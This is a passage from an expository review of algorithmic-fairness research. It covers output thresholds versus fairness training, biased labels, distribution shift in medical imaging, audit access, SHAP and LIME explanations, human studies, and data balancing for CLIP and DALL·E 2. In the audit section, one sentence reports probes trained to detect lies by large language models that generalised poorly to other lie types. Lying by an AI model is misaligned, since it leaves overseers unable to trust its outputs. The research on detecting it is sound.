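Unprocessing removes the second error by running the same calculation with no limit on r. It takes a model trained to be fair and finds the thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, regardless of the gap, which recovers an unconstrained version of the model.

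Suppose a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap, and an ordinary model is 81% accurate with a 20-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 83% and its gap to 22 points. The ordinary model stays at about 81%, since a model trained only for accuracy tends to have nearly the same best threshold for every group. The fairness-trained model therefore has the better scores. The researcher then applies output correction to those scores with r = 0.05. If accuracy returns to 80%, thresholds on the same scores can achieve as much as the fairness training did.

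### Results from 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested four learning algorithms: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They combined these with five fairness methods. Two change the data. One learns a new representation of it, and the other, a correlation remover, adjusts the features so that none is correlated with the protected attribute. The other three methods, two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method and FairGBM, which is built for gradient boosting, constrain the training. Not every method works with every algorithm, so they tested 16 pairings, plus the four algorithms on their own.

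For each of these 20 options, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings in each of 11 scenarios, or 1,000 models per scenario. Ten scenarios came from five US census tasks, such as predicting a person's income or commuting time, each run once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The last came from a medical survey. The six datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows.

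In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then corrected that model's outputs for every value of r, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new test data. At every level of disparity, the corrected model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

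The data methods did worst. Learned representations could make the error rates nearly equal, but accuracy fell sharply, and the correlation remover also offered poor trade-offs. The best competitors were FairGBM and the main version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. The latter took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while fitting the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

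After unprocessing, the models trained with these two constraints had about the same accuracy and the same gaps as ordinary models. This suggests that the constraints had mostly changed the decision thresholds rather than what the models had learned about people.

Fairness methods applied to the data or during training may still be useful. After unprocessing, the most accurate model was one built with the correlation remover on two of the five census tasks with four groups, and one built with constrained training on a third. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may gain accuracy simply because they use more computing time. They advise taking the most accurate model available, however it was trained, and then setting the thresholds.

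The 11 scenarios are also not fully independent, because ten of them use the same census survey. The other uses the medical survey, and its results had the widest confidence intervals. With only two racial groups, the uncorrected models for employment and for change of address had gaps below 1 percentage point, so there was almost nothing to correct.

### Conditions that would favour prevention

The experiment required knowing each person's race when making the decision. A firm that doesn't have that information or may not use it can't set thresholds by group, so prevention is most clearly justified there, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat.

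Changing the fairness criterion helps prevention less than one might expect. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared four data methods, five training methods and Cruz and Hardt's output correction under several criteria. In one test, the models predicted who had public health insurance, and the selection rate for every group defined by sex, age or race had to be within 10% of the overall rate. Only two of the ten methods met this limit. Output correction did so with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for an uncorrected model, and Agarwal and colleagues' training method did so with 49.6%. The data methods, which included relabelling and resampling, missed the limit even at their strongest settings.

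Prevention did better when the output was a score for a human to consider. Defrance and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Without any fairness method, the rate was 81.2%. A penalty during training kept it there at every limit they tried, but output correction lowered it to between 68% and 70%. Thresholds turn a score into a yes or a no, which discards the ranking within each answer.

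Small or complex data could also favour prevention, because the scores are then likely to be further from the best possible ones. Cruz and Hardt used only tables with tens of thousands of rows or more, on which gradient boosting works very well. They leave open whether their findings hold for images and text.

They also left out reweighing, the simplest data method and the one with the best record in other studies. Both data methods they included change the features, which tends to destroy useful information. Their results therefore provide little evidence about methods that change only the weights of training examples.

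### Reweighing against thresholds on synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight methods, including reweighing, but trained their models on artificial records instead of real ones. Software measured statistics of the real data, added random noise, and generated new records from the noisy statistics. This technique, called differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the result, but the noise can also widen the gaps between groups.

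The benchmark used three real datasets and one simulated one, three learning algorithms, 12 levels of privacy and 20 repetitions. Reweighing was the most consistent of the three data methods. It reliably narrowed the gap in selection rates with a moderate loss of accuracy, but it narrowed the gap in true positive rates less. Learned representations brought both gaps close to zero but reduced accuracy much more, and sometimes produced data with only one outcome, from which no model could learn.

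Output correction did better still. To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy U and gap m into a single distance from a perfect result:

distance = √(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²)

The best output method had a smaller distance than the best data method in 72.8% of pairings, and it beat the best training method in 79.2%. The average advantage over the data methods was small, at 0.02. For a model with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap, that is equivalent to narrowing the gap to about 16 points at the same accuracy.

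The output methods were tuned on real records, while the other methods had only artificial ones, which could have given the output methods an unfair advantage. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test using privacy-protected records for the tuning and reached the same conclusion. The formula is a more serious limit because it gives equal weight to accuracy and the gap. Someone who cares more about one of them could rank the methods differently.

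### When output correction widens the gap

A method that works better on average doesn't necessarily improve every case. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used one standard implementation of output correction to pursue demographic parity in 21 combinations of model and dataset, in areas from criminal justice to farm lending. The correction narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 combinations where it initially exceeded 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially under 5 points.

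Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from datasets with tiny groups. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The measured gap was the difference between the highest and lowest rates of any group, however small. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in all four cases.

In the fifth case, the thresholds were fitted to the same records as the model, a random forest that had memorised them. Its scores on those records were almost perfect and did not show how it would score new people. The correction widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, but when the thresholds were fitted to separate records, the gap fell below 1 point. The dataset had only 395 pupils, and if a fifth of them were in the test set, chance alone could move the gap by about 20 points.

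Failures to reduce gaps that were already small are harder to interpret. For farm loans, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points with gradient boosting. But the uncorrected model predicted default for only about 2% of borrowers, so its gap could hardly have been large, while the corrected model predicted default for 16% to 19%. The ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' rate improved from 0.65 to 1.04.

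Predicted defaults rose sharply at least partly because the thresholds were chosen for a different goal. Narla's software maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on defaulters and on reliable borrowers. When defaults are rare, this favours predicting many more of them. Narla did not test balanced accuracy without the fairness constraint, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from each.

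In consumer lending, the same setting made predicted default rates nearly equal across income levels, but only by raising them for everyone. Before the correction, the model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the true rate. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more poor borrowers than before, and the ratio alone would not show this.

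These results show that anyone correcting a model should fit the thresholds on fresh records and compare each group's actual rate before and after the correction. They aren't evidence that prevention would have done better, because Narla tested no data or training methods.

### Combining stages

Nagireddy and colleagues tried nine combinations of data, training and output methods on seven datasets. The effect of combining methods depended on how unfair the model was to begin with. When the impact ratio started below 0.6 and a data method did not raise it to 0.8, adding an output method that reverses some borderline decisions raised it further. Adding a training constraint instead had no effect.

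When the data method had already brought the ratio close to 1, a further step often overcorrected, so that the model substantially disadvantaged the group it had previously favoured. Extra steps also reduced accuracy and made individual decisions harder to explain. Nagireddy and colleagues tested the explanations with a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision, and its estimates became less reliable with each added step.

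In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) ran a larger search with 12 methods and seven learning algorithms. They first used simulated patients, and built each dataset around a fault that a particular method should be able to fix. Single methods narrowed the equalized odds gap by an average of 1.8 percentage points and hardly affected accuracy. Combinations narrowed it by an average of 3.3 points but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The effect of combinations varied widely, from widening the gap by 23 points to narrowing it by 94.

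Developers therefore can't predict the effect of combining methods by adding up the effect of each one. They have to measure the gap after each step and stop when it is small enough.

### Scoring a correction against biased labels

Nearly all these benchmarks treat the recorded labels as the truth. That is reasonable for the census tasks, where the label might be a person's reported income, but for hiring decisions it can reverse the result.

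Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified. The records are right about the men but list 25 of the qualified women as unqualified. Model A reproduces the records, and Model B selects exactly the people who are actually qualified.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured on the records | 100% | 87.5% |
| Equalized odds gap on the records | 0 points | 33 points |
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 100% |
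| True equalized odds gap | 50 points | 0 points |

A benchmark that uses the records would rank A above B on both accuracy and fairness. The records list 75 women as unqualified, including 25 qualified women whom the managers marked down. The benchmark would count those 25 as B's false positives, giving B a false positive rate of one third for women.

Few real datasets have a second set of labels that is closer to the truth. In the best-known example, which Lenders and Calders published in 2023, the researchers primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess whether pupils would pass an exam. The dataset also includes the pupils' actual results.

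Defrance and colleagues trained their ten methods on the guesses for 856 pupils. When they scored the models against other guesses, fairer models were less accurate, which is the usual trade-off. When they scored the same models against the actual results, fairer models were more accurate, and the methods that had looked better by the usual measure did worse. The exact order of the methods means little with so few pupils, but the reversal is what we would expect from the example above.

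*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal on this dataset. Its method, which describes how the bias entered the labels, predicted the actual results better than the standard methods did, but the standard methods appeared better when scored on the biased guesses. The new method had an advantage because the researchers supplied the rate at which the guesses were biased, which an employer would not know.

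Selection rates can also be misleading. Narla cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the usual measures showed parity. When they measured the disparity with data from an audit study instead, it was still about 10 percentage points.

Researchers who lack a second set of labels can add a known bias to a real dataset. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed between 20% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones and, separately, removed members of the group from the data. Changing labels did far more damage than removing members, mainly because the model selected a smaller share of the group's qualified members. Even the 20% change had a sizeable effect. Benchmarks that assume labels are correct therefore omit one of the most harmful faults in data.

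These tests have their own weakness because the experimenter chooses the bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added bias to fair data and found that fairness methods made the model more accurate on the original data. But it also shows, as Blum and Stangl's proofs did, that success depends on matching the fairness criterion to the way the bias arose. Tests with added bias therefore show what a method can do when its assumptions hold, and developers still have to judge whether those assumptions hold for their own records.

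### When the population changes

All the methods are fitted to one population, but the model may then be used on another. In the last section's example, a university made men's and women's average scores equal by adding 10 points for everyone in human-computer interaction, where 80% of the women and 20% of the men worked. At a university where half of each sex works in that sub-field, the bonus adds 5 points to both averages and leaves the original 6-point gap. Adding 6 points to every woman's score would still work there, but it would overcorrect at a university where women averaged only 3 points less than men. The same problem arises with hiring tools when real applicants differ from the people in the training data.

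Medical imaging offers the best evidence, because researchers can test a model from one hospital on scans from others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, protected attribute, training method and settings. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. Several training methods closed this gap in Boston with little loss of overall performance.

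Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-ray datasets from elsewhere in the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models that diagnosed well in Boston also diagnosed well on these datasets, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more the correlation was weak, and in the other 8 it was at least 0.5, including 0.98 for fairness by age in diagnosing fluid around the lungs.

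The fairest models in new places were often those whose internal representation of an X-ray contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race. This favors prevention, since only a change to the data or the training can remove such information. But Yang and colleagues didn't test group thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show whether prevention or later correction transfers better.

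In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested a data method designed for this problem. They trained an image generator on existing scans and used it to create more examples of rare conditions and underrepresented groups. They reported that this made classifiers fairer on data from new settings.

Later results are less encouraging for generic methods. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) describes models that outline the heart in MRI scans and were less accurate for one ethnic group. Repeating that group's scans in the training data narrowed the gap on scans from the original source. It neither narrowed the gap nor improved accuracy on an outside dataset, but this was a weak test because even the uncorrected model showed no significant gap there.

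A more specific remedy did improve accuracy for both groups on the outside data. The researchers had found that the scans of different ethnic groups differed mainly outside the heart, so they cropped the images to the heart before tracing it.

Souligne and colleagues also tested their 12 methods with a larger change between the training and test data. They trained models to predict strokes in 8,777 patients with an irregular heartbeat in six US states, and tested them on 2,383 patients in five other states two years later. The share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28%, and the share of patients who had a stroke within two years rose from 7% to 15%. The equalized odds gap narrowed in only 22.3% of the runs with a single method and 26.2% of the runs with a combination of methods. On average, the gap grew by 7 points with single methods and 16 points with combinations.

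The best combination was reweighing followed by an average of models trained on equal numbers from each group. With a random forest, it reduced the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points without reducing accuracy. But Souligne and colleagues chose it from many runs based on its results on the test patients, so it might do worse on others. The gaps are also imprecise because the test data included only about 350 strokes. If strokes were equally common in every group, only about 50 of them were among Black women. The researchers also didn't report results for new patients from the original states, so readers can't tell how many of the failures were due to the change of population.

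Such changes can also affect output correction. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study that predicted long-term opioid use, concludes that a change in how common the outcome is can distort decision thresholds, and recommends tuning them for each subgroup. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of medical studies, adds that a successful test on another hospital's past records doesn't guarantee the same result in use, because populations continue to change.

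Thresholds are easy to refit if a hospital knows the outcomes of enough local patients. For the stroke model, those patients' records would be at least two years old, because it takes that long to find out who had a stroke.

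## Experiments on whether audits and explanations find discrimination

The proofs about audits mostly assume that the auditor sees only the model's answers. Auditors often ask to look inside the model as well, but firms resist to protect trade secrets or personal data. Researchers have begun to measure how much that access would help auditors.

### What an auditor gains from more access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small neural networks and tried to estimate each one's gap in selection rates between groups. Each network learned from 5,000 invented cases to make yes-or-no decisions based on five numbers, one of which recorded the person's group. To get a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some networks during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it.

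The auditor, called a probe, was also a neural network. It estimated the gap from a set of test cases, half from each group, and the audited model's responses to them. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 of the models, whose true gaps they had measured on 10,000 other cases, and then tested it on 253 models not used in training.

The experiments varied three of the probe's resources together. The probe received between 4 and 100 test cases and had between 500 and 200,000 adjustable parameters. Its access to the model started with only the decisions, then added the raw score behind each decision, and then the three internal layers one at a time.

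| Resource | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| More test cases | 4 to 10 percentage points, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| A larger probe | 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of cases |
| More access | 1 to 3 points |

With 100 cases and a large probe, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately from the model's decisions alone, and seeing inside the model hardly improved the estimate. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of those decisions.

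The result for probe size is less informative than the result for test cases. An auditor can estimate this gap by subtracting one selection rate from the other, which takes almost no computing. The probe's input also grew with the number of cases, so the smallest probes had to pass thousands of numbers through one or two artificial neurons, and larger probes were bound to do better. The researchers' charts also show the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a real auditor should expect larger errors.

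### Checking that the answers are genuine

Access matters much more when the auditor doubts the firm's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained another 1,500 small models and simulated a firm that sometimes reported the model's response to a different case. They tested whether a new probe could distinguish these false responses from honest ones. Its score was how often it rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%.

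A probe that saw only the decisions scored about 50%, regardless of its size or the number of cases, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which application produced it. Averaged over the other settings, adding the raw score raised accuracy by 8 points, the internal layer nearest the output by 6, the layer nearest the input by 5, and the middle layer by almost nothing. Together these gains bring the score to about 69%, so even with full access the probe got roughly three in ten comparisons wrong. More cases helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

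A firm can therefore reasonably refuse internal access if the auditor only wants to measure a gap and trusts the answers. If the auditor doesn't trust them, either deeper access or a binding record of the answers would help.

These experiments are weaker evidence about large deployed systems. A real hiring model may use hundreds of features, and the auditor may not know which group each applicant belongs to. An auditor of one such system also wouldn't have a thousand similar models with known gaps to train a probe on. Goyal, Cen and Ho intend their method for researchers, who can use it to find general patterns. The experiment also covered only demographic parity.

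The finding that data matter more than access for measuring a gap probably holds for models of any size, since selection rates depend only on a model's outputs. The error figures may not hold for other models. In a third experiment, on language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, probes trained to detect one type of lie scored 99% on that type but averaged 67% on others. More training data sometimes made them worse on the other types.

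### How attribution methods assign credit

An audit that finds a gap doesn't show what causes it. Feature-attribution methods try to do this by giving each feature part of the credit for a single output. (A language model can also describe its reasons in words, which is a different kind of explanation.)

LIME, introduced in 2016, needs only black-box access to a model. It makes many altered copies of an application, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula adds up points for each feature, and these points are the explanation.

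SHAP, introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average score of all applicants and reveals one applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected score when it is revealed. The change can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

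contribution of feature j = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j. |S| is the number of features in S, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have had a career break. Half of the applicants hold a certificate, which is unrelated to both sex and breaks. The model isn't given anyone's sex. It gives 100 points to applicants with a certificate and no break, 60 to those with neither a certificate nor a break, and 20 to everyone with a break. The employer hires everyone who scores above the average of 50.

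A woman with a certificate and a career break scores 20, which is 30 points below average. SHAP divides those 30 points as follows.

| Order in which the features are revealed | Career break | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Break first | −30 | 0 |
| Certificate first | −40 | +10 |
| Average | −35 | +5 |

According to the explanation, her career break lowered her score by 35 points and her certificate raised it by 5. This describes the model correctly, and a man with the same two features would get the same explanation. But the employer hires 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.25. Sex can't appear in the explanation because it isn't one of the model's inputs. A reader would see the discrimination only if they knew that women are four times as likely as men to have had a career break.

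### Methods that disagree

LIME would divide the credit differently from SHAP. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of break and certificate, its formula subtracts 60 points for a break and adds 20 for a certificate, a ratio of three to one. If a copy's weight halves with each change to the woman's application, the figures are about 67 and 13, or five to one. SHAP's ratio is seven to one. All three ratios are calculated correctly. They differ because the certificate matters only for people without a break, and there are several reasonable ways to summarise that in one number per feature.

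In this example, all three versions rank the break as most important, but explanations of larger models do not always match in this way. Nagireddy and colleagues describe a study in which LIME, SHAP and methods that measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input often disagreed in unpredictable ways. They conclude that no single method works well for every purpose, so anyone who relies on one should test it for their particular task.

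Earlier research also found that explanations were systematically worse for minorities, according to Popoola and Sheppard. This can happen when a simple formula built to imitate an opaque model fits the majority better than the minority, a difference that high overall accuracy can hide.

Popoola and Sheppard propose a fairness criterion for the explanations themselves. People who are alike in every feature relevant to the task should have the same chance of getting any given explanation, whatever their group. If a lender approves two otherwise identical applicants from different groups but penalises one more heavily for debt, the explanations fail this test even though the outcomes are equal.

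The employer's model passes the test if a career break counts as relevant to the job. It fails if only the certificate counts, because among applicants with a certificate, women lose points for a break much more often than men. So the test doesn't show whether a career break is a legitimate reason to deduct points, which is the point in dispute.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations added after training can't be used to certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because certification would require causal assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data alone. They cite research showing that a firm can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent.

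### Whether explanations help people notice

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusion. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with the help of a model's prediction. The model favoured men, predicting in each round of ten applicants that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

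For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender, which these participants could see. For the others, it used the applicant's university, and some universities were women's colleges. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. The table shows the chart's effect in the first round, before anyone had mentioned bias.

| Effect of the chart on | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
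|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of participants who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Share of women predicted to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men predicted to repay on time | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Women's share divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

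The chart helped people see that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people with a chart made decisions less favourable to women than people without one did. Their measured accuracy rose by 4 and 2 points, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because the researchers had assigned genders so that women paid late more often. Following the model's bias therefore counted as accurate.

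Participants' comments suggest that those who saw the chart sometimes adopted the model's assessment of a women's college. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Without a chart, participants tended to rely on their own impressions of the universities.

People whose chart showed the model penalising women directly were less likely to think that the model worked well, yet they followed its bias more closely. Those who saw the university version found the model more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, but reported no significant increase in confidence. So asking people whether they trust a model is a poor way to find out how much it influences them.

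Other studies had similar results. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after the researchers removed both the model and the explanations. They also cite a 2022 study in which explanations that highlighted protected features made people override the model more often, including when this made the outcome less fair.

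### Telling people about the bias

Before the second round, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues told all participants that the model had favoured men. Some participants in the university version also learned which universities were associated with women. Among those who had a chart, the fairness rating then fell by 0.66 and the share of women predicted to repay rose by 10 points. Practice may account for part of these changes, because no group repeated the task without being told about the bias.

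Adding the full information mostly undid the damage from the chart. People with both decided about as fairly as people with neither, and the ratio of women's to men's rates differed by only 0.03 between the two groups. Those with both recognised the bias more often but didn't correct for it. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

A more recent experiment appears more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in invented cases, with criminal histories balanced across race and sex. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The gap between parole denial rates for Black and white candidates was smallest when people saw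 the chart.

But the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap, whichever race it favoured, and averaged the results. Chance produces a gap even in someone with no bias, and that gap is larger when there are fewer decisions. The last column shows the average gaps that someone would have if they decided every case by flipping a coin.

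| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported race gap | Gap expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 19 points | 20 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers. Still, the whole improvement in the race gap could be due to chance. Participants' overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would show whether the chart helps.

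Both experiments used members of the public, and professional loan officers or parole boards might respond differently. Participants also saw one case at a time, which makes a difference between groups hard to notice, whereas an auditor can find it by counting decisions by group.

### What explanations are good for

Explanations are more useful to a developer who wants to fix the model and knows which group each person belongs to. In the example with the career break, women's scores average 32 and men's average 68. The developer can average each feature's SHAP contributions separately for women and men. The career break's contribution averages −18 points for women and +18 for men, while the certificate's averages zero for both, so the break accounts for the whole 36-point gap.

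Daish and colleagues describe another way to find the source of a gap. The developer measures the gap, shuffles one feature at random among the applicants, and measures it again:

contribution of a feature to the gap = original gap − average gap after shuffling

If the developer shuffles the career breaks, the gap in average scores falls from 36 points to about zero. Daish and colleagues didn't test this method on a real model; the charts in their experiment came from random numbers. The method also works less well if a model relies on hundreds of weak proxies, each of which contributes too little to stand out.

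After finding the feature, the developer's next step is to ask whether career breaks predict good work or only past hiring. If they predict only past hiring, the problem may lie in the labels, and deleting the feature could shift it to another proxy. Finding the cause can also lead to a better repair, as it did when the researchers in the last section cropped their heart scans.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. People can read the model's rules directly, so they don't need a separate approximation that could be inaccurate for a minority or conflict with the results of another explanation method. Simple models are also easier to audit.

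But a readable model can still discriminate through a proxy. The model in the loan experiment was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the bars in the chart came directly from its weights. The participants had an accurate account of how the model worked but still didn't notice its bias against women's colleges. One of them, after learning that the model was biased, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

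## Experiments with language and image models

Most of the earlier experiments used tables with a row for each person and a column for the protected attribute. Language and image models learn from text and pictures that developers gather from the web. OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, far more than its staff could look through. Web data rarely record anyone's sex or race, so a developer who wants to balance the data usually needs software to guess these attributes. There is also no single label to balance, because the same model may screen CVs for one customer and assess loans for another. Those customers often have only black-box access to the model, through an interface.

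### Swapping the words

In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies each sentence in a text dataset, swaps the group terms, and adds the copy to the data. For example, "The nurse finished his shift" is added alongside "The nurse finished her shift". "Nurse" then appears equally often with each pronoun. Swapping terms with a simple word list causes mistakes, since "her" should sometimes become "his" and sometimes "him", and a swapped sentence about giving birth may make no sense.

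In a small test from *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a text classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between genders. Adding pronoun-swapped copies of sentences to the training data cut the gap to 0.7 points, though overall accuracy fell to 95.6%. When a language model rewrote the sentences to suit the context, the gap was 1.9 points.

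The method also works during pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. They measured how much better the models did on sentences that fitted the stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it. This difference shrank for both model sizes they tried, in line with a 2023 result by Biderman and colleagues. But the test measured only the link between pronouns and professions, so it doesn't show that the models would make fairer decisions about job applicants, whose CVs contain many other hints of their sex.

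### Balancing pictures and captions

An early large test of balanced data used CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the lists similar for pairs that belong together. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They distinguished two kinds of imbalance:

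representation bias = |target share of a group − its actual share|

association bias = |P(occupation | man) − P(occupation | woman)|

If 80% of the people in the pictures are men and the target is 50%, the representation bias is 30 percentage points. Association bias is the demographic parity gap, with an occupation in place of the favourable decision. The reported figure for each bias is the largest value over all groups or occupations.

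Software guessed the gender and occupation of the people in each pair. An algorithm then gave each pair a probability of staying in the data, chosen to remove both imbalances, and kept about 90% of the pairs. This extends the idea of reweighing to many overlapping groups and labels. A second version also removed the correlation between gender and proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". Without this step, a model might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

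Balancing the data worked best on representation. Models trained on unbalanced data favoured one gender even for pictures that gave no evidence of gender. Balancing reduced this preference, especially when it included the proxies. The data used last in training had the most effect, even when they made up only a tenth of the total. A developer can therefore correct this preference in an existing model with a short period of further training on balanced data, but more training on unbalanced data can bring it back.

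Associations between gender and occupation were harder to remove. They weakened gradually as the share of training on balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. Including the proxies made the results worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet all the conditions at once.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing with a newer design, SigLIP, and better-matched captions. They showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference.

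| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means that the model picked one sex 69% of the time. After balancing, the figure was still 65%.

Balancing had a mixed effect on quality. It removed many pictures of people from the training data. As a result, the CLIP models became worse at matching captions to pictures, which often showed people, but better at classifying images, most of which showed none. With SigLIP and the better captions, both abilities improved slightly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing helps but is not enough on its own, and recommended also constraining the model during training and correcting its outputs.

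### Two repairs to DALL·E 2

Developers also filter training data to remove violent or sexual content, which can introduce bias. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a model trained on unfiltered data generated more images of men than of women for the prompt "a ceo", and one trained on filtered data generated almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI suspected that women appeared in sexualised contexts more often on the web, and that the filters might also be biased.

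To repair this, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each remaining image a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images similar to those the filters removed therefore count for more. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of images rather than the filters' exact rule. The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

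The weights were meant to match the unfiltered data, though, and those data already favoured male chief executives. The weights therefore removed the bias that the filters had added but left the original bias in place. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats the warning for the next model, whose filters may have learned biases that affect how it depicts women.

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced another approach to the original bias, a technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users were 12 times more likely to say that images made with the technique included people of diverse backgrounds, though OpenAI didn't give the underlying percentages.

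The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. A researcher at Adobe entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and the picture showed a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, with weights based on the world's population (New Scientist, *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022).

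OpenAI diversified the pictures by rewriting the prompts, without retraining the model. This was quick and could meet a diversity target that the training data didn't. But it depended on the system recognising which prompts to change, and it left the model's own associations unchanged.

### Asking a language model to be fair

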